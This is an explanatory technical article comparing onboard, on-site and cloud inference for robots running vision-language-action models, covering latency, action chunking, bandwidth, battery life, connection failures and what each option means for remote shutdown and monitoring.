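# Where capable robots will run their AI, onboard or in data centers, and what it means for oversight

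## What does it mean for a robot to think onboard or in a data center?

A robot that uses a large AI model needs a computer to run the model. That computer can be a chip the robot carries, a server in the same building, or a rack of processors in a data center hundreds of kilometres away. Running a finished model to get an output is called inference, and where a robot "thinks" means where inference happens. Training, the process that produces the model, happens in data centers either way. The location of inference affects how quickly the robot can react, what it costs to build, and who has any control over it after it leaves the factory.

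Suppose somebody asks a household robot to find a dirty cup and carry it to the sink. Errands like this are common examples in the field. *Offload or Overload* (Pohland, Foukas and colleagues, 2026), a measurement study from Microsoft and UC Berkeley, uses collecting all the dirty dishes in an office as its standard task. It splits the task into perception (working out what is where), planning, navigation and manipulation (grasping, lifting and placing).

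### From camera image to motor command

A robot has already done something very close to the cup errand in real homes. In *π0.5*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) tested a model from the company Physical Intelligence in three homes that were not in its training data. Each robot had a wheeled base, two arms and four cameras, and an instruction could be as simple as "place the dishes in the sink".

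The model first uses the four camera images and the instruction to output the next subtask as a phrase, such as "pick up the cup". It then takes that phrase, the views from the forward and wrist cameras, and the current joint positions, and outputs a short sequence of targets for the positions of the arms, grippers and torso and the speed of the base. Each time step takes 18 or 19 numbers, and there are 50 time steps per second. A proportional-derivative controller uses simple arithmetic to push each joint harder the further it is from its target, and damps the motion so that the arm does not overshoot. Black and colleagues put no path planner, collision check or anything else between the model and the controller.

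Engineers call the slow part, which picks the subtask, the planning layer. The action layer is the fast part, which turns the plan into motor commands. Black and colleagues write the division as a product of two probabilities, where "observation" stands for the camera images and joint positions:

p(actions, subtask | observation, instruction) = p(actions | observation, subtask) × p(subtask | observation, instruction)

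The instruction appears only in the last factor. Once the model has output "pick up the cup", the movements depend on those words and on the observation, and the original request plays no further part. In principle, then, one computer could work out the subtask and another the movements, with only a short phrase passing from the first to the second. (π0.5 itself uses a single model for both.)

*Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), a survey of 89 works, describes other designs that pass down a path drawn on the image, a picture of the goal, or a motion command. In the survey's "dual-system" models, the slow network passes the fast one a set of internal numbers. An inspector with access to the link could read a phrase or look at a picture, but could not directly interpret those numbers.

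The successor model, described in *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), is a better guide to how often each part of the system runs. Each run of the model produces an action chunk, a batch of 50 time steps that covers one second of movement on most of its robots. The robot carries out only the first 15 or 25 steps before a newer chunk, computed from newer images, replaces the rest. So the model runs two or three times a second, while the joints get a new target 50 times a second. A separate image generator adds to the plan with pictures of what the scene should soon look like, and makes new ones whenever the subtask changes or four seconds have passed. Motor control, the lowest level, works in milliseconds, according to the survey *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (AEI Team, 2026).

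| Part of the system | What it produces for the cup | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Planning layer, subtask | The words "pick up the cup" | Less often than the action layer runs |
| Planning layer, goal picture | An image of the gripper closed on the cup | At each new subtask, or after 4 seconds |
| Action layer, one model run | A chunk of 50 future targets | 2 to 3 times a second |
| Action layer, output | The next target in the chunk | 50 times a second |
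| Joint controller | The push on each motor | Every few milliseconds |

Chunks make a slow or distant model usable, because the robot can keep moving on the old chunk while a computer works out the next. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (Jiang, Clemons and colleagues, 2026), a study from Nvidia, describes the tradeoff. The more of each chunk a robot carries out before the model runs again, the smoother its motion and the less computing it needs, but the slower it responds when something changes. If a cat knocks the cup over halfway through a chunk, the arm keeps reaching for where the cup was.

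### Two kinds of model

Both Physical Intelligence models are vision-language-action models, or VLAs, which take camera images and an instruction and output robot movements. Developers usually start from a model that has already learned from images and text on the web and train it further on recordings of robots at work, so a VLA can recognise a mug that no robot in its training data picked up. The name dates from Google's RT-2 in 2023. Kadam and Parsa find that most recent VLAs have between 3 and 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), and that a newer group with under one billion runs on consumer graphics cards. The largest language models have trillions of parameters.

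*From World Models to World Action Models* (2026) describes a basic world action model in which one network generates video of the near future, such as a gripper lifting the cup, and a second network works out the movements needed to make that happen. Generating video takes many passes through a large network, so these models usually need much more computation than a VLA.

Some world action models generate no video when they run. Their developers train them to predict video but skip that step on the robot. *Physical AI* (2026), another survey, covers several of these models, including Fast-WAM. In a towel-folding test on a real robot, the version of Fast-WAM that output only actions finished sooner than one that first predicted the future, but the latter had the highest success rate of the Fast-WAM variants. π0.5, an ordinary VLA, beat both versions. This is only one task, and the real-world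 evidence is thin, but it is a reason not to assume that future robot models will need too much computing power to run onboard.

### Three places, and a mixture

Pohland and colleagues built all three options in one testbed. For onboard inference, which runs on hardware the robot carries, they used Nvidia's Jetson modules, up to the Jetson Thor, Nvidia's current high-end computer for robots, which has 128 GB of memory. Their on-site servers were a machine with a modest graphics processor and a small workstation. The robots reached these servers over Wi-Fi or a private 5G network, which is a small mobile network covering one site. For data center inference, also called cloud inference, they rented a machine with a far more powerful processor from Microsoft's Azure service.

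*Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* sorts real deployments into three routes:

- **Fully onboard.** Engineers compress the model until it fits on the robot. The robot then has to supply the power, shed the heat and carry the cost, and its hardware caps what the model can do.
- **Fully cloud.** The whole model runs in a data center. Nothing needs compressing, but the robot now depends on the network and sends out pictures of wherever it happens to be.
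- **Hybrid.** Slow deliberation runs in the cloud and quick reflexes run on the robot.

This scheme has no separate route for an on-site server, although the survey discusses one as a machine that many robots might share. An on-site server can replace the data center in either of the last two routes.

The hybrid follows from the division into two layers. Chiam, Fong and Shan (2026), in *Where Does a Robot Think*, an article from the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, argue for moving the planning layer off the robot and keeping the action layer, the fast control loop, onboard. Round-trip time is how long a message takes to reach the server and come back, and jitter is how much that time varies. The planning layer can tolerate a fair amount of both because the action layer keeps working from the latest plan until the next one arrives. The action layer can't, because a command to tighten a slipping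 grip may be useless if it arrives a moment late, while "Go to the sink" would still be useful.

Suppose the connection drops while the robot is carrying the cup. A fully onboard robot keeps working. A robot whose whole model is remote can only finish its current chunk, which is less than a second of movement with π0.7's settings, and then needs a local routine to stop it safely. A hybrid robot can keep its grip and perhaps finish the current subtask, but it won't receive a new one. Chiam and colleagues call for local fallbacks: timers that detect when replies slow down, a regular signal whose absence means the link is dead, and an age limit after which the robot discards a remote command.

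The split between onboard and cloud computing need not fall neatly between planning and action. Google's Gemini Robotics keeps the main body of its model in the cloud and a small action decoder on the robot. In another hybrid, which the AEI Team cite, an onboard predictor with 7.4 million parameters produces action chunks, and the system calls on a large cloud model only when needed. A typical large open VLA is nearly a thousand times the size of that predictor. The AEI Team treat the split as a scheduling decision that software would keep revising as deadlines, battery charge, bandwidth and server load change. A robot built that way would have no fixed place where it thinks, so a regulator's record from the time of sale could be out of date the same day.

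### Why "edge" misleads

Engineers often use "edge" for computing outside a data center, but they don't agree on whether it means the robot's own computer, a nearby machine, or both. Jiang and colleagues refer to "edge GPUs" inside the robot and an "edge-server" near it in the same sentence. In *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence*, the robot's own computer is an "edge module", but the "edge side" is an on-site server, typically one workstation in a factory. Chiam and colleagues use "edge silicon" for the robot's chip, while Pohland and colleagues use "edge" for the machine at the other end of the robot's Wi-Fi connection. *Beyond LLM Serving* (2026) compares an "edge server" with onboard chips, while the "edge hardware" in *VLA-HWBench* (2026) includes onboard hardware.

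Treating on-site servers and chips inside robots as the same thing complicates speed measurements and hides a difference that matters for oversight. An on-site server stays in one place, so an inspector can find it. It may run a whole fleet, in which case unplugging it cuts every robot off from the model at once. The images it works from cross a network that the building's owner can record. A chip inside a robot moves with the robot, serves only that robot and works without Wi-Fi. Neither needs the internet, so the model's developer or a government agency may be unable to monitor either.

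### An old idea with a larger load

Robots were using remote computers before any of these models existed. In 2010 the roboticist James Kuffner coined the term "cloud robotics" in connection with a workshop talk on humanoids that would draw on networked computers. The European project RoboEarth, which ran from 2009 to 2013, built an online store of maps, object models and task descriptions for robots to share. In a 2013 experiment, a two-armed PR2 robot used Google's object-recognition service to identify what it was about to grasp. C2TAM, a mapping system from the same period, was already a hybrid. It moved map optimisation to the cloud but not visual tracking, which needed less computation. By 2017 there was also a term for using a nearby server, "fog robotics". Onboard chips then improved, but models grew even faster. Google's RT-1, from 2022, had 35 million parameters, while PaLM-E, a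 planning model from the following year, had 562 billion. Jiang and colleagues list the early RT models among those that ran in the cloud. With RT-2, the remote model chose the arm's movements, whereas the remote service in the 2013 experiment only recognised objects.

### What an overseer would ask

Where a robot's model runs affects who owns the chips it runs on. Chips in a data center belong to a company with a known address, which can refuse service, while onboard chips belong to whoever owns the robot. If the model has open weights, meaning that anyone can download its parameters and run them, its developer may not know that the robot exists.

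Remote shutdown means bringing a robot to a safe stop from a distance, by sending a command or withdrawing a permission. If a data center sends the robot its plan, the data center's operator can always cut that plan off, though a local action layer may still be controlling the robot's grip on a cup. A fully onboard robot can be stopped remotely only if someone built in a way to do it.

Where a robot's model runs affects who can see what the robot does. A model in a data center needs the robot's camera images, or something computed from them, so the model's operator has that data for at least a moment. A robot with an onboard model sends back only the telemetry (data about its state, surroundings and actions) that its maker set it up to send, which may be none.

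## How long can a robot wait for an answer from a server?

A data center gives its operator some control over a robot only if the robot can wait for the data center's answers. The longest acceptable wait ranges from less than a hundredth of a second for some of the robot's software to several seconds for other parts.

Balance allows the least delay. Engineers often model a standing robot as an upside-down pendulum. Once it starts to tip, its lean grows by a factor of about 2.7 in every interval of √(h/g), where h is the height of its centre of mass and g is the acceleration due to gravity. If the centre of mass is one metre up, that interval is 0.32 seconds, so the lean would more than double during a 273-millisecond wait for a distant server. Legged robots usually run balance and joint control several hundred to a thousand times a second. This software is small, so there is little reason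 to move it off the robot anyway.

| Control loop | How often it runs | Time for one cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Balance and joint control | Several hundred to 1,000 times a second | 1 to a few ms |
| Next target from an action chunk | 50 times a second in π0.5 | 20 ms |
| Model run that produces a chunk | 10 times a second ("acceptable") to 100 ("high-performance") | 100 ms to 10 ms |
| Slow half of a dual-system model | 5 to 10 times a second | 200 ms to 100 ms |
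| Choice of the next subtask | Once in several seconds | Seconds |

Jiang and colleagues based the two targets for producing chunks on ordinary cameras, which take 24 to 60 pictures a second. *VLALagBench* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark with several of the same authors, points out that the earlier study did not test how those rates affect task success. In its simulations, a delay of 100 ms nearly halved success at setting a bowl on a moving plate, but even 200 ms had little effect when the plate was almost still. The deadline therefore depends on how fast things move around the robot.

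### Adding up the delay

To compare locations, Jiang and colleagues wrote VLA-Perf, a program that calculates how long a VLA would take on a given processor and network. They published it in February 2026. It needs no robot, so it can cover combinations that nobody has built. It rests on three formulas:

total delay = time for all computing + time for all transfers

time for one operation = the larger of (calculations ÷ processor speed) and (bytes moved ÷ memory speed)

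time for one transfer = network latency + (bytes sent ÷ bandwidth)

The computing time is the sum of the times for all the model's operations, which run one after another. A processor can calculate and fetch data at once, so each operation takes as long as the slower of the two. The sum leaves out the time spent moving data within one processor.

Jiang and colleagues applied the formulas to π0, the predecessor of π0.5, on a two-armed robot with three cameras. π0 has about 2.7 billion parameters. The part that produces movements has 293 million of them and turns random numbers into an action chunk in ten passes. At two bytes per parameter, the ten passes read 5.9 gigabytes. The Jetson Thor's memory delivers 270 gigabytes a second, so the reading alone takes 22 ms. The arithmetic takes far less time, because this part of the model does about 54 calculations for each byte it reads, and Thor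 could do nearly 1,500 in the time it takes to fetch one.

Once they count the other data the processor has to move, Jiang and colleagues get 26 ms for this stage and 53 ms for the whole model. Nvidia's B100, a data center processor with memory about 30 times as fast, takes 3 ms to run it.

Most of the B100's delay therefore comes from the network. For 5G, Jiang and colleagues assume a delay of 10 ms in each direction and an upload speed of 80 megabits a second. The round trip takes 20 ms, computing takes 3 ms and uploading the camera images takes about 5 ms, for a total of 28 ms.

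| Where π0 runs | Modelled delay | Distance a hand moves at 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| B100 in an on-site server, Wi-Fi 7 | 8 ms | 0.8 cm |
| B100 in the cloud, fast wired link | 23 ms | 2.3 cm |
| B100 in an on-site server, 5G | 28 ms | 2.8 cm |
| Jetson Thor, onboard | 53 ms | 5.3 cm |
| B100 in an on-site server, 4G | 73 ms | 7.3 cm |
| B100 in a distant cloud, 4G | 273 ms | 27 cm |

The 23 ms figure is for a robot connected by cable. By the same formulas, a walking robot on 5G would need about 48 ms to get an answer from that cloud server, only slightly less than Thor takes onboard. So a data center can compete with the best onboard chip over a good link, but not if the mobile connection is poor or the data center is far away.

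### Best cases, not measurements

These delays are all best cases, because VLA-Perf assumes that every operation runs at the full theoretical speed of the hardware. Jiang and colleagues checked its predictions against a version of π0 that other engineers had tuned for the RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. The tuned version ran at 73% of the predicted speed with one camera and 83% with three. With three cameras, it took 36.8 ms instead of the predicted 30.4 ms.

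That check covered one card and no network, and later measurements suggest a wider gap between predicted and actual times on other hardware. *VLA-HWBench* reports that π0.5 takes 318 ms on a Thor with unoptimised software, and 44 ms with tuned software and parameters cut to four bits each. With tuned software at the 16-bit precision that VLA-Perf assumes, it takes 73 ms. On an H100, an older data center processor, Wen and colleagues found that 99% of π0.5 runs finished within 18 ms, whereas VLA-Perf predicts 6 ms for π0. The two models and their inputs differ somewhat, so the gap can't be stated as a meaningful exact percentage, but real software is clearly much slower than the ideal on both kinds of chip.

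Allowing 25 ms for 5G leaves the ranking mostly unchanged. The H100 then takes 43 ms in total, compared with 73 ms for Thor, or 44 ms for Thor at four bits.

The assumptions about images matter more. In VLA-Perf's 5G case, the 5 ms for uploading corresponds to about 46 kilobytes, roughly a tenth of the size of three uncompressed images. Sending the images uncompressed would take 45 ms and raise the total to about 68 ms, slower than Thor. *Wireless Edge-Assisted Adaptive Latent Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action Models in Physical AI* (Temiz and Erol-Kantarci, 2026) does assume uncompressed images in its simulation of robots that can use either their own chip or a nearby server. Each request sends 2.4 megabits from two cameras and gets back about 140 bytes of actions. Upload speed therefore matters more than download speed, and on mobile networks it is usually much lower.

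VLA-Perf also assumes that every message has the same latency and that every robot has a processor to itself. Latency varies on real connections, so a robot has to be able to handle replies that arrive later than average.

### Moving while the server computes

A robot can hide much of the delay by moving while it waits. In the simplest arrangement, though, it carries out part of a chunk, sends new images and stands still until the next chunk arrives. These pauses do harm beyond the lost time. In one of Wen and colleagues' simulated tasks, a robot arm had to drop a package into a moving basket. A delay of 200 ms cut the arm's average approach speed by 34%, so it fell behind the basket.

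Asynchronous inference removes the pause. In the version *SmolVLA* (2025) describes, the robot sends its next observation to the server before it has finished the current chunk. This works only if the steps the robot carries out from each chunk, plus the steps that pass during the delay, don't exceed the chunk's length. A π0.5 chunk has 50 steps of 20 ms. A delay of 273 ms uses up 14 of them and leaves up to 36 to carry out, so even the slowest connection in the table need not make the arm stop.

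A robot can also send new requests before earlier ones are answered. In VLA-Perf, this raises the rate for a distant cloud server over 4G from 3.7 model runs a second to about 50, but each answer still arrives 273 ms after the images it is based on.

Late answers can clash with what the robot is already doing. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) gives the example of an arm whose current chunk of actions takes it over an obstacle, while the next chunk takes it under. If the arm switches partway, it lurches. Averaging the two paths makes the change gentler but could send the arm straight at the obstacle.

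Their solution, real-time chunking, treats the new chunk like a photograph with a piece missing. It works in four steps:

1. The software estimates the coming delay cautiously, by taking the longest of the recent ones.
2. It freezes the steps that the arm will have carried out by the time the new chunk is ready, since nothing can change those.
3. The model fills in the following steps so that they join up with the frozen ones. It keeps close to the old plan at first and follows it less and less further on.
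4. The last steps lie beyond the end of the old chunk, so the model generates them afresh.

Black and colleagues tested this with π0.5 on two-armed robots. The six tasks included lighting a candle with a match and plugging in a network cable, and the comparison took 480 trials and 28 hours of robot time. The model ran on a server on the local network, and the researchers then added 100 or 200 ms of delay to imitate a larger model or a distant data center. With real-time chunking, the robots worked as fast as they had without the added delay, even when the total delay was around 300 ms. With the stop-and-wait method, they slowed down steadily as the delay grew. Two methods that averaged overlapping chunks made the arms shake so hard under the added delay that they triggered the robot's protective stop. Real-time chunking lengthened each model run from 76 to 97 ms.

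Developers can avoid that extra computing while the robot runs by simulating delays during training, as *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking* (2025) does. But they have to choose the range of delays beforehand, so a model prepared for an on-site server might do badly when run from a data center. *VLASH* (2025) corrects for the robot's own movement. It adds the actions that the robot will carry out during the delay to the current joint positions and gives the model the result as its starting point, but the camera images are still old.

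### When something unexpected happens

None of these methods helps if the cat knocks the cup over just after the robot has taken its latest images. The next chunk may be smooth and on time, but the model will have computed it from images taken before the cup fell.

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FASTER*, worked out how long a robot takes to respond to a sudden event. Let D be the delay for one answer and E the time the robot spends carrying out each chunk. The average reaction times are:

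stop-and-wait: 1.5 × D + 0.5 × E

asynchronous: D + 0.5 × E

The response comes soonest, after D, if the event happens just before the robot takes its images. It comes latest if the event happens just after, because the robot also has to wait for the next round of images. The averages are halfway between these two times, so moving while waiting saves only half of one delay on average.

If the robot sends one request at a time, E must be at least D, so the shortest average reaction time for asynchronous inference is about 1.5 times D. By VLA-Perf's figures, that is about 80 ms for Thor and 410 ms for the distant cloud over 4G. A hand moving at 1 m/s would travel 8 cm and 41 cm, respectively, before the robot began to respond. Sending requests more often would bring the average closer to D, but not below it.

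Lu and colleagues reduce the delay D by having the model finish the first movement of a chunk early, so that a server can send it while the model computes the rest. This helps where computing causes most of the delay. It would help little in the distant cloud case, where computing accounts for only 3 of the 273 ms.

In *What Makes a VLA Reactive?*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) tested π0.5 on moving objects, in simulation and on real robots. Methods that keep the motion continuous did better than methods that only cut the delay. This may not hold for sudden events, because steady movement, such as that of a conveyor belt, is easier to allow for than a person's hand appearing unexpectedly. They also found that predicting chunks of about one second worked best, which suggests that developers can't make robots tolerate ever longer delays just by lengthening the chunks.

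So a robot that works near people needs a way to react without relying on a distant server, even if the server's average delay is acceptable.

### Splitting the model between robot and server

A hybrid could plan on a server and handle quick reactions onboard, but the most obvious way to make one from an existing VLA works badly. Jiang and colleagues modelled a π0 whose large vision and language part runs on a server's B100, while the small part that produces movements runs on the robot's Thor. The small part can't start until it receives the large part's KV cache, the numbers that a language model stores at every layer for every piece of its input. π0 stores 512 numbers for each of about 800 pieces of input at each of its 18 layers, so the server has to send about 15 megabytes. A finished action chunk of 50 steps for 14 joints would take only 1.4 kilobytes.

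Downloading the cache takes 44 ms over Wi-Fi 7 and 258 ms over 5G. Thor then needs its usual 26 ms to produce the movements. Over Wi-Fi 7, the split model takes at least 70 ms, compared with 53 ms when everything runs onboard and 8 ms when everything runs on the server. The split model was faster than Thor alone only over a 10-gigabit cable, and few robots with their own graphics processor are connected by cable.

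The robot could reuse an old cache while the next one downloads, but bandwidth would still be a problem. Sending five updates a second would take about 600 megabits a second per robot. Jiang and colleagues assume 5G downloads at 500 megabits a second, which is too slow for one robot, and a Wi-Fi 7 link that five robots would fill.

These objections apply to one place to split the model. If the model is instead split between the planning layer and the action layer, the message between them can be as short as "pick up the cup", which is 15 bytes. Bandwidth then no longer matters, and a subtask that lasts several seconds is barely affected if its instruction arrives 273 ms late.

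*Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, August 2026) splits the model at a point between these two. The cloud half is a VLA with 7 billion parameters. It sends the local half a compact set of features, with one list of numbers for each of 56 positions (eight future steps in seven dimensions of movement). The local half consists of a small vision network and a small network that outputs actions. It combines the current camera image with the last features it received and never waits for new ones.

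The features also have to be useful when they arrive late, so Peng and colleagues train the model to handle delay. They take two images from the same recording, one current and one up to 20 steps older, and run both through the cloud half. In both cases, the local half gets the current image, and the model is trained to produce the action that is right for the current moment. The gripper's position in the old image does little to predict that action, but the goal and the choice of object still help. The cloud half therefore learns to send mostly information that changes slowly, and the local half learns to get the rest from the current image.

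They tested the model on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, with random delays of up to 40 steps, or two seconds. It succeeded in 64% to 78% of trials, depending on the group of tasks, compared with 92% to 98% without delay. *VLASH*, the best of the other methods they tried, succeeded in at most 6%. On one group of tasks, with delays of up to half a second, the full model succeeded 94% of the time. Its success rate dropped to 81% without the local camera image and to 85% without training on old images.

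Peng and colleagues also had a real arm put a toy bear in a box. In half of the trials, the target moved by up to 10 cm while the arm was reaching. With one second of added delay, the split model succeeded in eight out of ten trials when the target stayed still and in seven out of ten when it moved. VLASH failed all twenty. The target's movement is a small example of the sudden changes that make a fully remote model fail, and the local camera let the arm correct for it.

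The evidence is still limited. Ten trials can't reliably distinguish a 70% success rate from a 90% one. Objects in LIBERO mostly stay where they are until the robot moves them, so an old image is less misleading there than it would be in a busy kitchen. The local half ran on a workstation with a powerful graphics card, so the test did not show how fast it would run on a robot's own chip. Peng and colleagues add that even the goal may be out of date after a long disconnection, so a robot of this kind would still need a local fallback.

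## What happens when the same robot tasks are run onboard and off the robot?

Running all of a robot's models onboard affects more than delay, because mapping, planning, driving and grasping then share one computer and one battery. In March 2026, Pohland and colleagues published measurements of these tasks on onboard, on-site and cloud hardware, which they describe as the first study of its kind.

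### Three robots and five workloads

The three robots varied widely in price. Stretch 3, a wheeled robot with one arm for grasping, costs $25,000. TurtleBot 4 costs about $2,000 and has no gripper. The third was a pair of fixed SO-101 arms, at about $300 each, with a camera on each arm and another overhead.

TurtleBot did two jobs. It used software called VLMaps to build a map labelled with the objects it saw, and it drove around a corner where the researchers had put an obstacle that wasn't on its map. Stretch had to find out whether the lab door was open. The two arms, running π0.5, had 70 seconds to pass a tape from one to the other and put it in a box. The fifth workload was DreamZero, a world action model with 14 billion parameters, which worked from recorded video of a robot reaching for a frying pan. The researchers repeated each task twenty times.

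The tests used three of Nvidia's Jetson boards: the Orin Nano with 8 GB of memory, the Orin AGX with 32 GB and the Thor with 128 GB. Navigation needed about 2 GB and DreamZero more than 120 GB. Everything except DreamZero, together with the operating system, needed about 50 GB, so of the three boards only Thor could hold these models all at once. The 64 GB version of the Orin AGX, which wasn't tested, should also have had room. A smaller board could load each model as needed, but every swap would take many seconds.

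For comparison, they ran the same tasks on their cloud machine, which had an A100 processor.

| Test | A100 (cloud) | Thor (onboard) | Orin AGX (onboard) | Orin Nano (onboard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to map 30 seconds of video, relative to the A100 | 1 | 1.6 | 4.8 | Could not run |
| Time to check the door | 312 s | 360 s | 511 s | Could not run |
| Success at avoiding the hidden obstacle | 100% | 100% | 100% | 70% |
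| Time for one run of π0.5 | 60 ms | 144 ms | 440 ms | Could not run |
| Success at handing over and boxing the tape | 80% | 80% | 30% | Could not run |
| Time for one run of DreamZero | 6.2 s | 19.3 s | Could not run | Could not run |

The handover task shows the effect of a slow computer most clearly. The Orin AGX took so long to compute each action chunk that the arms ran out of movements before the next one was ready, so they moved in jerks. The failures occurred when the arms were picking up the tape and passing it across, where an error of a few centimetres is enough to drop it. The arms were using real-time chunking, which had kept Black and colleagues' robots at full speed with a total delay of around 300 ms, but it didn't prevent the jerks here, where computing alone took 440 ms.

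This result is worth taking seriously, even with only 20 trials per computer. The success rates of 80% and 30% represent 16 and 6 successes. If the two computers were equally good, a gap at least that wide would occur about 0.4% of the time, by Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small samples.

Thor did as well as the A100, although each model run took more than twice as long. Past a certain speed, a faster processor may therefore improve results little on a task like this. The Orin's score also depends on the software. If tuning sped up the Orin as much as it sped up Thor in *VLA-HWBench*, one run of π0.5 would take about 100 ms on the Orin, less than it took on Thor in this test.

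The Orin Nano failed at navigation for a different reason. On average it updated its map about as quickly as the other boards, but its slowest updates took up to half a second, so the robot detected the obstacle too late. Slowing the robot down would help but would make it less productive.

DreamZero was too slow on both Thor and the A100. Each output covers 1.6 seconds of movement, according to Chiam and colleagues, so to keep a robot moving, Thor would need to run the model twelve times as fast and the A100 four times as fast. Renting a cloud processor solves this problem only if it is much newer than the A100, like the two Nvidia GB200s that DreamZero's developers used.

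### Delay on the network

The A100's results came over a very good connection, with a round trip of less than 15 ms. To test a worse one, Pohland and colleagues ran π0.5 on their on-site workstation, an Nvidia DGX Spark, and added a highly variable delay averaging 10 ms in each direction. Success at the handover fell from 80% to 70%. Replacing the workstation with the A100 brought it back to 80%.

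The drop is weak evidence. If these tests also had twenty trials each, it is a difference of two successes, and two equally good setups would differ by at least that much about 70% of the time. Thor also took 84 ms longer than the A100 over each chunk and did no worse, so an extra 20 ms should not matter much, unless the workstation was already close to its limit. Variation in the delay might do more harm than the average delay, since one late chunk can leave an arm with no actions to carry out.

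The same added delay also cut success at avoiding the hidden obstacle from 100% to 80%, a gap that would arise by chance about one time in nine.

The network often accounts for less of the delay than the model does. Physical Intelligence measured a delay of 139 ms for a mobile robot using a remote model, including 97 ms for the model, 21 ms for the network and 11 ms for resizing the images. The network's share is smaller still for models that answer in words. *Vision-Language Models on the Edge for Real-Time Robotic Perception* (Ahmad, Hafeez and Zaidi, 2026) describes a test in which a Unitree G1 humanoid sent camera images and questions to a model with 11 billion parameters. An answer took 1,600 ms from a server attached to the local mobile network and 1,685 ms from Nvidia's cloud service. The two locations used different processors, so the 85 ms difference can't be attributed to distance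 alone. On the nearby server, generating the text took more than 85% of the time.

Changing the model made far more difference than changing the location. A model with 2 billion parameters on the same nearby server answered in less than half the time the cloud had needed, but it got 28% of the questions in a robotics benchmark right, compared with 41% for the larger model.

### What the cameras send

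Bandwidth was a clearer obstacle than delay. The three cameras on the SO-101 setup each produced 30 images a second at 640 by 480 pixels. Pohland and colleagues needed about 100 megabits a second to upload them, even after compressing them without losing any detail. Jiang and colleagues assume 80 megabits a second for a 5G upload, so a single robot would overload that link.

H.264, a common video format that discards some detail, lowered the stream to 12 or 6.5 megabits a second, depending on the quality setting, but the arms then failed more often. Across manipulation and mapping, compression reduced accuracy by up to nearly 20%.

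Part of the 100 megabits comes from sending continuous video. A model that runs three times a second needs only three pictures a second from each camera. Nine pictures of this size come to 66 megabits uncompressed, and lossless compression would reduce that. A robot could save bandwidth without losing detail by sending only the pictures the model will use. It would still have to send them in bursts, and each burst would add delay on a slow link.

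On a weak link, this robot mapped more objects when it sent small, frequent pictures than when it sent large, infrequent ones. The researchers used the map from full-quality video, at 20 megabits a second, as the reference, and it contained 59 different objects. Below 2 megabits a second, sending one full-size picture a second preserved 42 of those objects, while shrinking the pictures to 160 by 120 pixels and sending 15 a second preserved 48.

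Robots on the same Wi-Fi network can also slow each other's connections. When the researchers replayed Stretch's upload of about 50 megabits a second from several devices on one Wi-Fi 6 network, the average round trip for another device rose to nearly 25 ms, with a standard deviation of up to 50 ms. The test had no interference from neighbouring networks, which most homes and offices have.

### Battery life

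Running the models elsewhere saves power. Stretch 3 carries 216 watt-hours of battery, and its sensors and motors draw about 30 W. If a Raspberry Pi drawing 6 W only relays data to a server, the battery lasts:

216 Wh ÷ (30 W + 6 W) = 6.0 hours

Pohland and colleagues measured the power of the Jetson boards with a smart plug and found that a large one drained the battery up to 160% faster. That means 2.6 times the 36 W, or about 94 W in total, of which the onboard computer takes about 64 W:

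216 Wh ÷ (30 W + 64 W) = 2.3 hours

Moving the models off the robot therefore extends battery life by up to 3.7 hours. This is an estimate from average power, not a measurement from running the robot until its battery was flat. The gain would be smaller for lighter workloads and larger if the robot ran several workloads at once.

Much of the gain in running time depends on the 6 W figure. Chiam and colleagues expect a robot that uses a data center to carry 20 to 30 W of electronics for image processing and the wireless link. With that hardware, Stretch would run for 3.6 to 4.3 hours, which is still longer than 2.3 hours but loses around half of the gain.

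How much running time a robot gains from offboard computing also depends on its battery and how much power its body uses. A humanoid stores about 2,000 watt-hours and draws a few hundred watts in normal motion, according to Chiam and colleagues. If its body takes 300 W, replacing a 64 W computer with a 6 W relay extends its running time from 5.5 hours to 6.5. TurtleBot's battery holds only 26 watt-hours, which would power a 64 W computer for 24 minutes even if the robot never moved.

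Microsoft, which employs six of the study's seven authors, sells cloud computing through Azure. In September 2026 the company wrote in the summary of a blog post, *Offloaded inference for real-world physical AI robotics*, that moving inference off the robot "can improve task success". The March measurements support that claim for a robot with an Orin, but on the handover task Thor did as well as the cloud. The low-power relay and the short round trip to the A100 also made remote computing look better than it would at many sites. The researchers did, however, report the harm from delay and compression in detail, and concluded that no single location is best for every robot.

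### When the connection fails

In these tests the connection could be slow or crowded, but it never dropped out. Robots at work can't count on staying connected. In slides from 2026, the humanoid robot maker Agility says its robots have limited computing power and run "on unreliable WiFi".

Wi-Fi problems may have led Sunday Robotics to change the design of Memo, its wheeled home robot with two arms. According to the news aggregator Digg, Sunday moved the model that controls Memo onto the robot in July 2026 because variation in Wi-Fi delay had become a main cause of failure. Sunday's own report on the model from the same month, *ACT-2 Preview* (2026), does not mention the move or sort the failures by cause, so the explanation rests on a secondhand account.

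Sunday's figures make it plausible. Memo folded and stacked 778 of 785 garments in homes that had supplied none of its training data for the task, though humanoid.guide's *Sunday declares laundry "solved"* (2026) points out that Sunday chose the homes and did the grading itself. A successful fold took 2 minutes 19 seconds on average, so the robot failed seven times in about 30 hours of folding. If the Wi-Fi had caused one more failure every four hours, the failure rate would have doubled. In the tape test, where one attempt in five failed anyway, nobody would have noticed a fault that rare. Network problems that hardly matter in a laboratory demonstration can therefore cause a large share of the remaining failures once a robot is reliable enough to sell.

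Such faults are hard to predict from the average delay. A robot running DreamZero remotely needs a new answer every 1.6 seconds, and Chiam and colleagues point out that it stalls as soon as one arrives late. It makes 2,250 requests an hour, so even if 99% of the answers arrive in time, it stalls about 22 times an hour. A robot that moves around a building is especially prone to stalling, because its connection can freeze briefly when it switches between Wi-Fi access points, or between Wi-Fi and 5G.

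The age limit that Chiam and colleagues propose for remote commands has to depend on the type of command. Half a second may be too long for an action chunk, but in *Communication-Aware Robot Execution for Cloud Inference under Spatially Heterogeneous Connectivity*, Liu, Ohsita and colleagues (2026) let a driving robot accept a new destination up to 15 seconds after asking for one. Each answer also has to include the time its images were taken, because a message that has just arrived may describe the room as it was several seconds ago.

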